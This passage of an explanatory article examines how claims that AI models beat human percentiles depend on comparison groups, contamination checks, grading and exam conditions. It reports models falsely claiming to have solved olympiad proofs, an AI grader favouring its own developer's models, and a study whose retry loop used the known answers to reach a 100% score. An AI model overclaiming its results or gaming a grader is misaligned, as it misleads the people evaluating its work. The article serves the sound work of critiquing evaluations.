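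The choice of group also changes how much progress a reader sees. Going from GPT-4o to o1 is a gain of 78 percentile points among active users and 61 among all users. The gain in rating is 865 points in both cases, and an Elo gap has a direct interpretation:

chance that o1 finishes ahead of GPT-4o = 1 / (1 + 10^(−865/400)) ≈ 0.99

The ratings are better than the percentile for comparing two models. The percentile is useful for comparing a model with people, but the reader needs to know who those people are.

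Near the top, a rank is more informative than a percentile. OpenAI gave an early version of its o3 model a rating of 2724, which it placed at the 99.8th percentile. The remaining 0.2% of the 89,352 active users is about 180 people, which fits OpenAI's statement that o3 would rank among the top 200. In the table of all users, the 99th percentile starts at 2157 and the highest rating is 4009, so o3 and o1-ioi at its best (2214) both count only as above the 99th percentile. OpenAI noted in early 2025 that the very best competitors were still much stronger than o3, which is easy to miss when reading the 99.8 figure.

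### Expert scores that nobody measured, or measured twice

Many tests of language models were never human exams, so they have no table of candidates' scores. Developers instead compare models with a human baseline, which should be the measured result of a stated group of people on the same test, though sometimes no one has measured it.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8% without testing a panel of experts. For subjects based on real exams, they used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made an educated guess. The people they tested were crowd workers without special training, who got 34.5% right.

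The 89.8% was a reasonable way to indicate how much room models had to improve, but it is much weaker as a line between human and superhuman. Nobody is at the 95th percentile in 57 subjects, so the figure describes a hypothetical group of specialists. Most candidates for a licensing exam also aren't experts yet. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU, 1.8 points below the line, and o1 scored 90.8%, 1 point above it. A two-point error in the guesses would reverse one of these results.

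The baseline for GPQA came from experts. The test consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to answer with a web search. Experts in a question's field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified later, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access.

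Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions usually described as those that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Scoring the same validators on these questions overstates expert accuracy. Suppose every expert independently has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly. Both validators will be right on about 42% of the questions (0.65 × 0.65). They score 100% on that subset, but a new expert would average only 65%.

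Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the validators' score on Diamond as 81.2%. Since that is below 100%, the selection rule must have been somewhat looser than usually described, but it still favoured questions the validators had got right. The experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to answer the Diamond questions in 2024 apparently did much worse. The figure that circulates for PhD-level experts is 69.7%, which appears, for example, in insidejob.pages.dev's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), an anonymous listing that gives no origin for it.

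o1 got 77.3% of the Diamond questions right on a single attempt. Its lead over "experts" depends on which of these figures it is set against:

| Expert baseline | Who and what | o1's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | validators, wider question set | 12.3 |
| 69.7% | PhD-level experts, Diamond | 7.6 |
| 74% | validators, wider set, discounting mistakes | 3.3 |
| 81.2% | validators, Diamond | −3.9 |

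OpenAI called o1 the first model to beat human experts on GPQA Diamond, while Stanford HAI gives that distinction to o3, which scored 87.7% a few months later. The claims differ because they use different expert baselines, and each is correct for its own. Other authors confuse the baselines. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives 65% as the expert score on Diamond, although that result comes from the wider GPQA set.

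A fresh group of experts is the right comparison for judging whether the model would beat a specialist who hasn't seen the questions, so 69.7% is the better baseline in principle. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had said in its announcement how many experts took part and how long they had. The best score on Diamond was 95.45% (189 of 198 questions) in September 2026, when Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed the test as saturated and no longer in use for new models. The choice of baseline now changes only the size of the model's lead, which is 14 points over the validators and 26 over the PhD-level experts.

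Even within one group of experts, "expert level" can mean the score of the average expert, the best or the weakest, and these may be ten points apart. In 2024, OpenAI described o1's score of 78.2% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, as competitive with human experts. Stanford HAI compares models with the best human expert, who scored 88.6%. No model had matched that by February 2026, when the leading model had 88.2%.

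### Small groups and missing conditions

A percentile from a small group is much less precise than it looks. Suppose a model beats 18 of 20 specialists. That is 90%, and a headline might put the model in the top tenth of the profession. If the 20 are a random sample, the standard method for the 95% interval is to find the lowest and highest true percentiles that are still compatible with the result:

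- At a true percentile of 68.3, a model would beat 18 or more of 20 people only 2.5% of the time.
- At a true percentile of 98.8, it would beat 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The interval therefore runs from roughly the 68th percentile to the 99th, so almost a third of the profession could be better than the model. Beating 180 of 200 people also gives 90%, but narrows the interval to about the 85th to 94th percentile. Even if the model beat 20 out of 20 people, its true percentile could be as low as the 83rd.

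These intervals account only for sampling error. Specialists who volunteer for a study may be more motivated than their colleagues or have more free time, and recruiting more volunteers of the same kind doesn't correct for that. The Codeforces tables include tens of thousands of people, so they have almost no sampling error, and nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison group comes from the decision about whom to include.

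Readers often can't tell how many people a model was compared with. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a person or model answers questions about an image. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline, 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested, and 21 gave both. Only one paper stated a time limit for the human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, but readers can't reconstruct the testing conditions from the papers.

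To measure how much viewing time and seeing the question in advance affect human scores, researchers tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten image benchmarks. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Average accuracy in the online group ranged from 66.9% with brief viewing and the question only afterwards to 81.0% with unlimited viewing and the question first. On one benchmark the difference reached 24 points. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who saw the images briefly, but only 6 beat those with unlimited viewing.

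An 80-millisecond glimpse is not a fair test of human ability, so the range from 6 to 13 models overstates the uncertainty in a sensible comparison. But human scores can differ just as much between more ordinary conditions. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Participants in the new study scored at most 60.6%, on questions with only two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Kang and colleagues suggest that some targets were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. A model that scored 80% on V* would be far below the published human score but far above the new one.

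### Why keep comparing models with people

Raw scores are harder to interpret without a human comparison, even though choosing the comparison group can go wrong in many ways. In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got 50.6% right. On its own, this figure could mean that the clocks were very hard to read. But people got about 90% right, according to Stanford HAI, and when they were wrong their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for the models. The models were therefore failing at something people find easy. Even a fairly rough human baseline is enough to establish a gap of 40 points.

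Comparisons with people are also easy to understand, so wrong ones spread easily. Few people outside the field know whether 77% on GPQA is a good score, but almost anyone understands "better than most PhDs in the subject."

Better baselines are affordable, at least for short tasks. Kang and colleagues recruited most of their participants online, and they plan to release the responses and the experiment so that others can add questions. They recommend showing people the question first, letting them view the image at their own pace, and giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring. The last point matters a lot because restoring the original answer options in place of two choices lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. They also ask researchers to report the number of participants per question and how often those people agreed. Expert tests cost more because specialists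 are scarce and their time is expensive, so small groups will remain common. A developer can still publish the number of experts, how it recruited them, how long they had and the interval around the result, so that readers can tell whether "beats 90% of experts" rests on 20 people or 200.

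## Testing whether the model had seen the questions

Even with the right comparison group, a percentile is misleading if the model was trained on the exam questions and the human candidates had not seen them. Testers have four main ways to check for this: they can search the training data for the text of the exam, compare the model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff (the date its training data ends), reword the questions, or use new or unpublished questions.

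### How seen questions raise a score

In the clearest cases of prior exposure, a model recalls a specific question. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe giving GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem. GPT-4 replied with a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

A model can gain marks from much less than that. It may recall part of a solution and work out the rest, or it may have seen the same question with different names and numbers. Programmers often post solutions without the question, and a model can learn from those too. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) notes that contamination can also be indirect, because developers who use test results to choose between versions of a model are fitting it to the test, even if no question enters the training data.

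The mildest form of familiarity is practice on similar questions. OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice problems that come with MATH and GSM8K, two collections of mathematics problems, and advised readers to consider this when interpreting its GSM8K score. People also study past exam papers, so this practice doesn't make it unfair to compare the model with them, though it may make the score a poorer guide to other kinds of work.

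A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

score = a + c × r × (1 − a)

Here a is the model's accuracy on unseen questions, c is the share of the exam it has seen, and r is the share of its otherwise wrong answers on seen questions that recall corrects. Suppose a model would get 60% on an unseen exam, has seen 39% of the questions, and corrects half of its otherwise wrong answers on those questions through recall. It gets 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 67.8%. On the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, where a percentage point of accuracy was worth about 1.6 scaled points, the extra 7.8 points would lift a median first-time candidate to about the 76th percentile. For a model that would already get 95%, even perfect recall of the same questions would add less than two points.

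### Searching the training data

OpenAI looked for exam questions in GPT-4's training data by matching text. It removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question (or used the whole question if it was shorter). If any string appeared in the training data, OpenAI flagged the question as contaminated. It then recalculated each result using only the unflagged questions. The results selected below are for the version of GPT-4 that could read images.

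| Exam | Questions flagged | Result on all questions | Result on unflagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 39% | 163 (88th percentile) | 169 (97th) |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 (80th) | 165 (85th) |
| GRE Verbal | 25% | 169 (99th) | 169 (99th) |
| SAT Math | 7% | 710 (91st) | 700 (89th) |
| AP US History | 73% | 5 (89th–100th) | 5 (89th–100th) |
| GRE Writing | 100% | 4 (54th) | none |
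| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 (90th) | 298 (90th) |

OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall, since removing the flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them. The LSAT seems to support this most strongly. OpenAI flagged 39 of the exam's 100 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 got 25 of those right (64.1%), compared with 51 of the other 61 (83.6%). If GPT-4 had memorized the flagged questions, one might expect it to have done better on them than on the rest.

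But *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, an article in the newsletter The Kaitchup, points out that the two sets may differ in difficulty. Suppose the flagged questions were so hard that GPT-4 would have got only half of them right without having seen them before. Recall would then have added five or six correct answers, and an uncontaminated score would have been about 70 out of 100 rather than 76. In OpenAI's results, 7.6 percentage points of accuracy correspond to six points on the LSAT scale, so GPT-4's LSAT score would have been about 159. That is below the 83rd percentile, which OpenAI gives for a score of 161. The same answers are therefore compatible with a true percentile in the high 90s or one in the low 80s or lower.

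Chance may also have contributed to the gap. A gap as large as the LSAT's would appear between two random groups of questions a few percent of the time, and OpenAI made more than thirty such comparisons. A tester could separate difficulty from recall by checking how human candidates did on the same two sets. If they also did about 20 points worse on the flagged questions, difficulty alone could explain GPT-4's pattern. OpenAI's tables don't include this comparison.

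Another problem with the 97th percentile is that no human candidate has taken an LSAT made up of 61 selected questions, as The Kaitchup observes, so OpenAI had to apply the full exam's scale to a different test. The newsletter makes a small error in giving GPT-4's scores before and after the removal as 163 and 167. The 167 belongs to the version without image input, which rose from 161.

Text matching can also flag questions the model never saw. OpenAI searched for the question or its context and ignored the answer. This search flagged 45 of the 55 multiple-choice questions in AP English Literature. The exam uses passages from published works, so many of the matches may have come from the works themselves. GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions, getting 34 of 45 right compared with 6 of the other 10, but ten questions are too few to support a conclusion.

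Missed questions are the more serious risk for a high score. If a share f of a question's 50-character strings is in the training data, the chance that at least one of three random strings will match is:

chance of a flag = 1 − (1 − f)³

The method always detects a complete copy. It detects a question with half of its strings in the data 87.5% of the time, and one with a tenth of them only 27% of the time. These probabilities don't depend on the question's length, although The Kaitchup says the method can't reliably detect large overlaps because a long bar exam question may contain 1,500 such strings. The method mainly misses small overlaps and paraphrases. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. They suggest measuring similarity of meaning instead, but concede that no objective rule determines how similar is too similar. OpenAI also didn't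 check the data from the later stage of training, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model's behaviour. It considered that data unlikely to contain any particular question because there was so little of it.

The bar exam's 0% is reassuring but not conclusive. OpenAI's table lists 400 questions for this exam, but 400 is the maximum score, so it is unclear what text OpenAI checked. The written questions appeared in July 2022, ten months after GPT-4's main training cutoff of September 2021, which is separate evidence that the model had not seen them. The dates provide no such evidence for the multiple-choice practice exam.

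Outsiders can rarely run this kind of search, because most developers keep their training data private. Some test authors add a distinctive string to their files so that developers can find and exclude them. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, included such a string, but parts of it still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

### Comparing problems from before and after the cutoff

Without seeing a model's training data, a tester who knows its training cutoff can look for signs that it had seen the questions by comparing its scores on questions from before and after that date. When GPT-4 came out, the engineer Horace He tried it on easy Codeforces problems. It solved 10 out of 10 from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. The sample is small, but if age made no difference and GPT-4 could solve ten of the twenty, the chance that those ten would all be the older ones is 1 in 184,756.

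Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but solved none from after 12 September. A gradual rise in difficulty can't easily explain a change within a week, especially one that coincides with the stated cutoff.

These results don't undermine OpenAI's published Codeforces rating of 392, because OpenAI used recent contests. Older contests could have produced a much higher and much less informative rating.

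In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues ran a much larger version of the test. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. They recorded each problem's difficulty rating and how often its name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. They used the GitHub mentions as a rough measure of how often a model might have seen the problem.

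GPT-4's average pass rate on Codeforces was 37% for problems released before the cutoff and 16% for those released after it. GPT-3.5's fell from 27% to 13%. The pass rate is the share of test cases a program passes, so a program can get partial credit without solving the problem. GPT-4 also did better on pre-cutoff problems with more GitHub mentions. After adjusting for difficulty, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing on Codeforces and 47.8% higher odds on Project Euler. Roberts and colleagues found no significant link for GPT-4 on problems released after the cutoff.

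None of the models solved any of the 73 Project Euler problems released after the cutoff. The models had to give each answer directly instead of writing a program to find it, which makes many of the problems nearly impossible for people as well as models. The failures are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 couldn't have programmed solutions, but they make its successes on earlier problems look even more like recall.

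The newer problems might simply have been harder. Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in topics or difficulty, but their test could hardly have detected one. They used a chi-squared test, which measures how far two distributions differ, and they appear to have run it on shares of problems instead of counts. Their statistic for difficulty on Codeforces was 0.073. Using counts, with 500 newer problems (they had at least that many), it would be about 36, and anything above 7.8 would be significant.

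The same statistic also implies that at most 13.5% of problems moved between the test's four difficulty groups. Even if GPT-4 had always passed those problems before the move and always failed them after it, its pass rate would have fallen by at most 13.5 points, but it fell by 21. Problems could also have become harder within each group, so this isn't conclusive, but contamination remains the most plausible explanation for much of the drop.

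The study gives good evidence that GPT-4 had an advantage on older problems, but it is less clear what the model had memorized. GPT-4 was no better at recalling the titles of problems that appeared more often on GitHub, and it was worse at recalling their topic labels, perhaps because people rarely copy those along with the problem.

### Clean for one model, exposed for another

A test may be new to one model but not to another. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, works out which tests were new to each of two generations of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tests include the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year across two exams, and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

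| Contest | Released | Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | Qwen3 2507 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | February 2024 | possibly seen | possibly seen |
| AIME 2025 | February 2025 | not seen | possibly seen |
| AIME and HMMT 2026 | February 2026 | not seen | not seen |

A model's release date is a safer dividing line than its stated training cutoff. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a small amount of material from after its September 2021 cutoff, but a fixed model can't have learned from a contest held after its release. The release date is less reliable when a company updates a hosted model without changing its name, or when other researchers train a released model further on data that contains the contest. The extra training data in *Seirênes* may overlap with AIME 2024, for example. Before that training, the model got only 10.2% on the 2024 paper, which suggests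 that it hadn't reliably memorized the solutions. A low score limits how much recall can have helped, but a high score wouldn't show whether the model had solved the problems or remembered the answers.

A contest also stops being a fresh test as new models come out. In September 2026, *USA* still included AIME 2025 among its tests, on the grounds that models with a training cutoff before February 2025 were less likely to have seen the questions. It added the 33 problems from HMMT February 2026 as a newer check.

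### Rewording the questions

If a model depends on the exact wording of a question, changing the names, numbers or phrasing should lower its score. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who changed details of a business school exam question in a way that wouldn't fool a person. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got the changed question wrong. A reader commented under their article that GPT-4 had answered it correctly every time in a brief trial. Both observations rest on a single question, so they are more useful as illustrations than as evidence about either model.

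A proper version of this test would also give both sets of questions to people. Suppose a model drops from 80% to 65% on the reworded questions, while people drop from 70% to 60%. The model probably lost ten of its 15 points because the reworded questions are harder, and it might have lost the other five or so because it had memorized the original wording.

A stable score doesn't rule out contamination either. Balunovic and colleagues argue that reworded problems still require the same reasoning as the originals, so a model that has learned the method for an original can often apply it to the reworded version. That may not matter to someone testing whether the model can handle a familiar type of question, but measuring how well it solves unfamiliar problems requires new questions.

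### Competition papers on the day of release

Mathematics contests supply new questions every year, and their organisers try to avoid problems that resemble earlier ones. Balunovic and colleagues test models for *MathArena* within hours or days of a contest, before developers have had time to train on its problems. They give each model four attempts at every problem and report the average.

They used the 2025 exam papers to check how far scores on the 2024 papers could be trusted. Comparing the scores directly would not separate contamination from a change in difficulty, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. If people at a certain rank scored 80% in 2024 and 75% in 2025, a model that scored 75% in 2025 should have scored about 80% on the 2024 paper. A score of 95% on that paper would be 15 points higher than expected.

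Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicted. The largest gap was about 40 points, for QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from the Qwen family. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and probably less common in training data. Results on the new exams therefore lowered many models' estimated ability on the AIME but largely confirmed it on HMMT.

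A single AIME has only 30 problems, so part of any one model's gap could be luck. With a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is about 5.5 points, and repeated attempts at the same problems don't reduce it. Testing more models doesn't fully solve this, because an exam that happens to suit language models would raise all their scores. The contrast with HMMT and the size of the QwQ outlier are better evidence of contamination than the average gap.

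New exams can include questions similar to problems already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched for such problems and found matches for 8 of the 30 questions on AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 on HMMT 2025. Most of these questions were easy enough that strong models would probably have solved them anyway, so the overlap had little effect on the results.

GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on HMMT 2025, while the top 1% of human participants scored 84.4% and 66.8%. However, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, six months after both contests, so its scores don't meet the project's standard for a contamination-free test. *MathArena* marks such results on its leaderboard, but a reader who sees only the claim that models beat the top 1% won't see that mark.

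Tests on newer problems give better evidence that the ability was real. In February 2025, Balunovic and colleagues found that reasoning models' strong results on older contests carried over well to new ones. They also tested models on recent Project Euler problems, this time letting them write and run programs. GPT-5 solved 55%, compared with the 0 out of 73 for earlier models, but running code accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

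At first, models scored much lower on harder fresh papers. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs, GPT-5 got 16 of the 42 points, three short of a bronze medal, even after choosing the best of 32 attempts at each problem. This low score doesn't suggest that its scores elsewhere came from memorization, since writing a proof is a different task from finding a number. Fresh papers have since confirmed very high scores too, including the full marks on the 2026 olympiad and on the day-old Korean entrance exam.

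### Public and unpublished IQ tests

IQ tests allow a similar comparison without waiting for a new exam. The website TrackingAI gives models a public test from Mensa Norway and an "Offline Test" whose questions it doesn't publish. According to Lott's *About TrackingAI*, the site normally averages up to seven recent runs of each test. IQ scales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score can be converted to a percentile on a bell curve.

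| Model | Public test | Unpublished test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, May 2024 | about 80 (9th percentile) | about 70 (2nd) |
| o3, April 2025 | 136 (99th) | 116 (86th) |
| Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 (99th) | 126 (96th) |
| Best model, September 2025 | about 140 (99.6th) | about 125 (95th) |

The results for the best models come from *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025), which took them from TrackingAI. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives both o3 scores, and the news site Aigazine gives those for Grok-4. Every score was lower on the unpublished test, but the best score there still rose by about 55 points between May 2024 and September 2025, compared with about 60 on the public test. Memorizing the public questions can't explain the rise on the unpublished test.

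Offline questions had already confirmed an earlier result. When OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 Mensa questions correctly in 2024, Lott wrote new questions and kept them offline to check whether the model had seen the originals. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 kept a large lead over other models on the new questions.

The difference between a model's two scores does not directly measure contamination, because the tests have different questions and scales. According to Lott, a perfect result counts as 151 on the public test but only 136 on the unpublished one, so a model that answered everything correctly would show a 15-point gap without having memorized anything. This effect may explain some of o3's 20-point gap, but how much depends on whether the scales also differ below the maximum.

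This problem has become worse as models have improved. In April 2026 the best public score was 145, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026), nine points above the maximum of 136 on the unpublished Offline Test. Jaš extended the Offline Test trend to 145 by September 2026, which is also above that maximum. AI IQ, a separate project, estimated GPT-5.5's IQ at about 136 in May 2026 (VentureBeat, 2026), but it uses a different method, and its figure is unrelated to the Offline Test's maximum.

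Keeping questions private also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check them for errors or judge whether they suit the purpose, and Balunovic and colleagues warn that the owner of a private test may give some companies access but not others. The questions may not stay private either, because testers have to send them to any model that runs on a company's servers, and the company could keep them. Publishing a new exam after testing avoids much of this, since others can then inspect the questions, but the exam can serve as a fresh test only for models that existed before it was published.

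## Checking the grading and the exam conditions

Even with new questions and a suitable comparison group, a percentile can be wrong because the graders were too generous or the model worked under easier rules than the human candidates. For essays and proofs, a reader should check whether the graders had an official rubric and training, whether they knew which answers came from a model, how closely they agreed with each other, and whether a model did any of the grading.

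### Rubrics, training and blind grading

Some exams have no public rubric. The US mathematical olympiad (USAMO) has no published solutions or marking scheme, so Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, wrote their own for the 2025 contest, using solutions posted on mathematics forums and checked by their graders. Like the contest, they gave up to 7 points per problem, with partial credit for real progress. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which describes software for running AI models on long tasks, uses a stricter standard for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), giving a proof 7 points if it is complete and none if any essential step is unproved.

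Suppose a model writes four complete proofs and two that each lack one step. A grader who takes off a point for each gap gives it 40 points out of 42, but under the stricter standard, which gives incomplete proofs no credit, it gets 28. The cutoff for a gold medal at the 2026 IMO was 29. Research problems have no rubric, so graders have to borrow a standard. Scientific American describes a test in which paid experts accepted proofs that a journal would have accepted with minor revisions. Some answers were so close to that line that the final scores depended partly on how the graders judged them.

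The dispute over GPT-4's bar essays showed that people who know a subject may not know how to grade it. Petrov and colleagues recruited four graders who had been on a national IMO team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. The graders practised on three problems from the 2024 contest, and two of them independently graded each 2025 problem.

Blind grading is harder to arrange, because a model's answers often look different from a person's. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, copied ChatGPT's answers onto an exam sheet by hand and put it among those of about 200 students. Ten teaching assistants graded the exam, one exercise each, without knowing about the experiment. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 20.5 points out of 40, just above the pass mark of 20. One assistant had overlooked a partial mistake worth half a point, so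 a small grading error accounted for the whole margin.

Bordt and von Luxburg then gave the same exam to GPT-4. It got 24 points, about the same as the average student, but this time the grading wasn't blind. The gain of 3.5 points therefore includes any effect of the graders knowing that the newer model had written the answers. Knowing this could have raised or lowered the score, since a grader may be impressed by a machine or may look harder for its mistakes.

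### How far trained examiners agree

Examiners with the same training and rubric can still disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three new essay questions on civil and commercial law to eight models and to 42 people preparing for the Thai bar exam, most of them students. The human candidates had three hours, wrote by hand and could not use electronic aids. Each model answered each question once, without tools or web search. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet the human candidates used, then shuffled all 50 booklets. The three certified bar examiners who had written the questions graded the answers without knowing that any came from a model.

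| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Average of all 8 models | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 13.1 |
| Average of 42 people | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

The usual pass mark for three questions is 15. Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that two of the eight models passed, but their table shows three, because GPT-5.4 Pro got 16. Correcting the count raises the models' pass rate from 25% to 37.5%, slightly above the human candidates' 35.7% (15 of 42). Eight models are too few to show which group is better, but the paper's remark that models could be said to "underperform" people on pass rate depends on the miscount. The best human candidate got 21 points, one more than the best models.

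All three examiners also graded the same 15 answers, from five of the candidates. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was only 0.36 overall (95% interval −0.09 to 0.71), but 0.75 on the first and third questions together. Most of the disagreement came from three answers to the second question that reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The official grading regulation doesn't specify how serious this omission is.

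A disagreement of that size can decide whether a candidate passes. Seven of GPT-5.4 Pro's 16 points came from the second question. If a candidate with the same marks had left out the decisive section and been graded by the strict examiner, that 7 could have been a 1, reducing the total to 10. A real session of the Thai bar exam has ten questions, so one contested answer would matter less there.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had models grade the 15 answers. The three models they studied most closely reached an alpha of 0.77, but this doesn't show that they grade better than the examiners. The models agreed largely because they applied the rubric in the same way, which may not be the correct way. On the contested answers, 22 of the 26 models tested gave marks roughly in line with the two lenient examiners, and none consistently marked as low as the strict one. Some models had cruder faults.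 Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini gave the contested answers high marks based on their conclusions.

### Olympiad proofs, from under 5% to full marks

By early 2025, the best models did about as well as top human competitors in mathematics contests that ask only for a final number. A model can get the right number from a flawed argument, so Petrov and colleagues tested whether models could write full proofs. They started within hours of the 2025 USAMO problems being released and gave each model four attempts at every problem. None of the six models in their first round of grading averaged more than 2.0 points out of 42, or about 5%. The models skipped essential steps or relied on unproved assumptions, and almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

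Petrov and colleagues later added five more models. An updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1, o4-mini 8.0 and Grok 3 2.0. These later answers were not fully anonymized for the graders, and the only four models to score above 5% were in this group. But bias is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the later models and the first round. On the first problem, DeepSeek-R1 averaged a perfect 7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.5, while no model from the first round averaged more than 1.5.

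Petrov and colleagues also used the human grades to test models as graders. They gave three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
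| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |

If o3-mini had been the only grader, QwQ would have scored highest of the eleven models, with more than half of the available points. o4-mini's grades were closer to the human ones, but it favoured answers from models made by OpenAI, its own developer, by an estimated 41%.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were still far from rigorous olympiad-level reasoning. That was a fair conclusion from their results in the spring, but it no longer described the best systems by July 2025. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at that month's IMO, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Both got full credit on five of the six problems. The companies said that the olympiad's coordinators had graded Google's answers and that three former medallists had graded OpenAI's.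 Google's score therefore came from the same graders as the students' scores. OpenAI chose its own graders, though graders have less room to be generous with proofs that are correct in every step than with partial ones.

The correction went out of date for some models before others. The public models that Balunovic and colleagues tested on the same IMO problems all scored below 40%. Yet other researchers reached the gold-medal level that year with public models by having them check and revise their own proofs, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out. So in August 2025 it was still reasonable to say that a public model couldn't reliably write olympiad proofs in one go, but wrong to say that language models couldn't write them. Low scores, like high ones, should be quoted with their date, models and method.

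Moshkov and colleagues entered a system built on Nvidia's open Nemotron models in the 2026 IMO. Official graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. It solved four problems completely and got one point on each of the other two. The Chinese social media company RedNote announced a perfect 42 that month, and Huawei also announced full marks. *AutoFyn Technical Report* describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems. Other AI models audited the proofs, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Only the Nvidia score is known to come from the contest's own graders, so the others are not strictly comparable with it. But the progress since the 5% score of March 2025 is far too large for grading differences to explain.

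AI graders had improved as well. The Nvidia system's internal checks and a separate panel of models both put its total at about 32, while the official score was 30. The error was small, but it came entirely from the two problems the system hadn't solved, where the models gave credit for arguments that the official graders rejected. Because the two sets of AI graders agreed, comparing them didn't reveal the error. The cutoff for gold was 29, so a two-point error could change a silver medal to a gold.

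### The perfect score on an MIT curriculum

A weak grader distorts a score more when it also decides whether the model gets another try. For *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (June 2023), Zhang, Florin and colleagues collected 4,550 questions from coursework and exams in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They reported that GPT-4, with no special prompting, correctly answered 90% of a test set of 288 questions without images. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and the questions it marked as unsolved went through further rounds with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism and instructions to answer as a particular expert. The reported success rate rose to 93%, 95%, 97% and finally 100%.

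Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, in *What follows is a critical analysis*, examined the published data and code within days. Their objections, some of which Wccftech (2023) summarized, concerned each part of the experiment:

- **Grading loop:** the program used the recorded correct answer to decide whether GPT-4 should try again with a different method.
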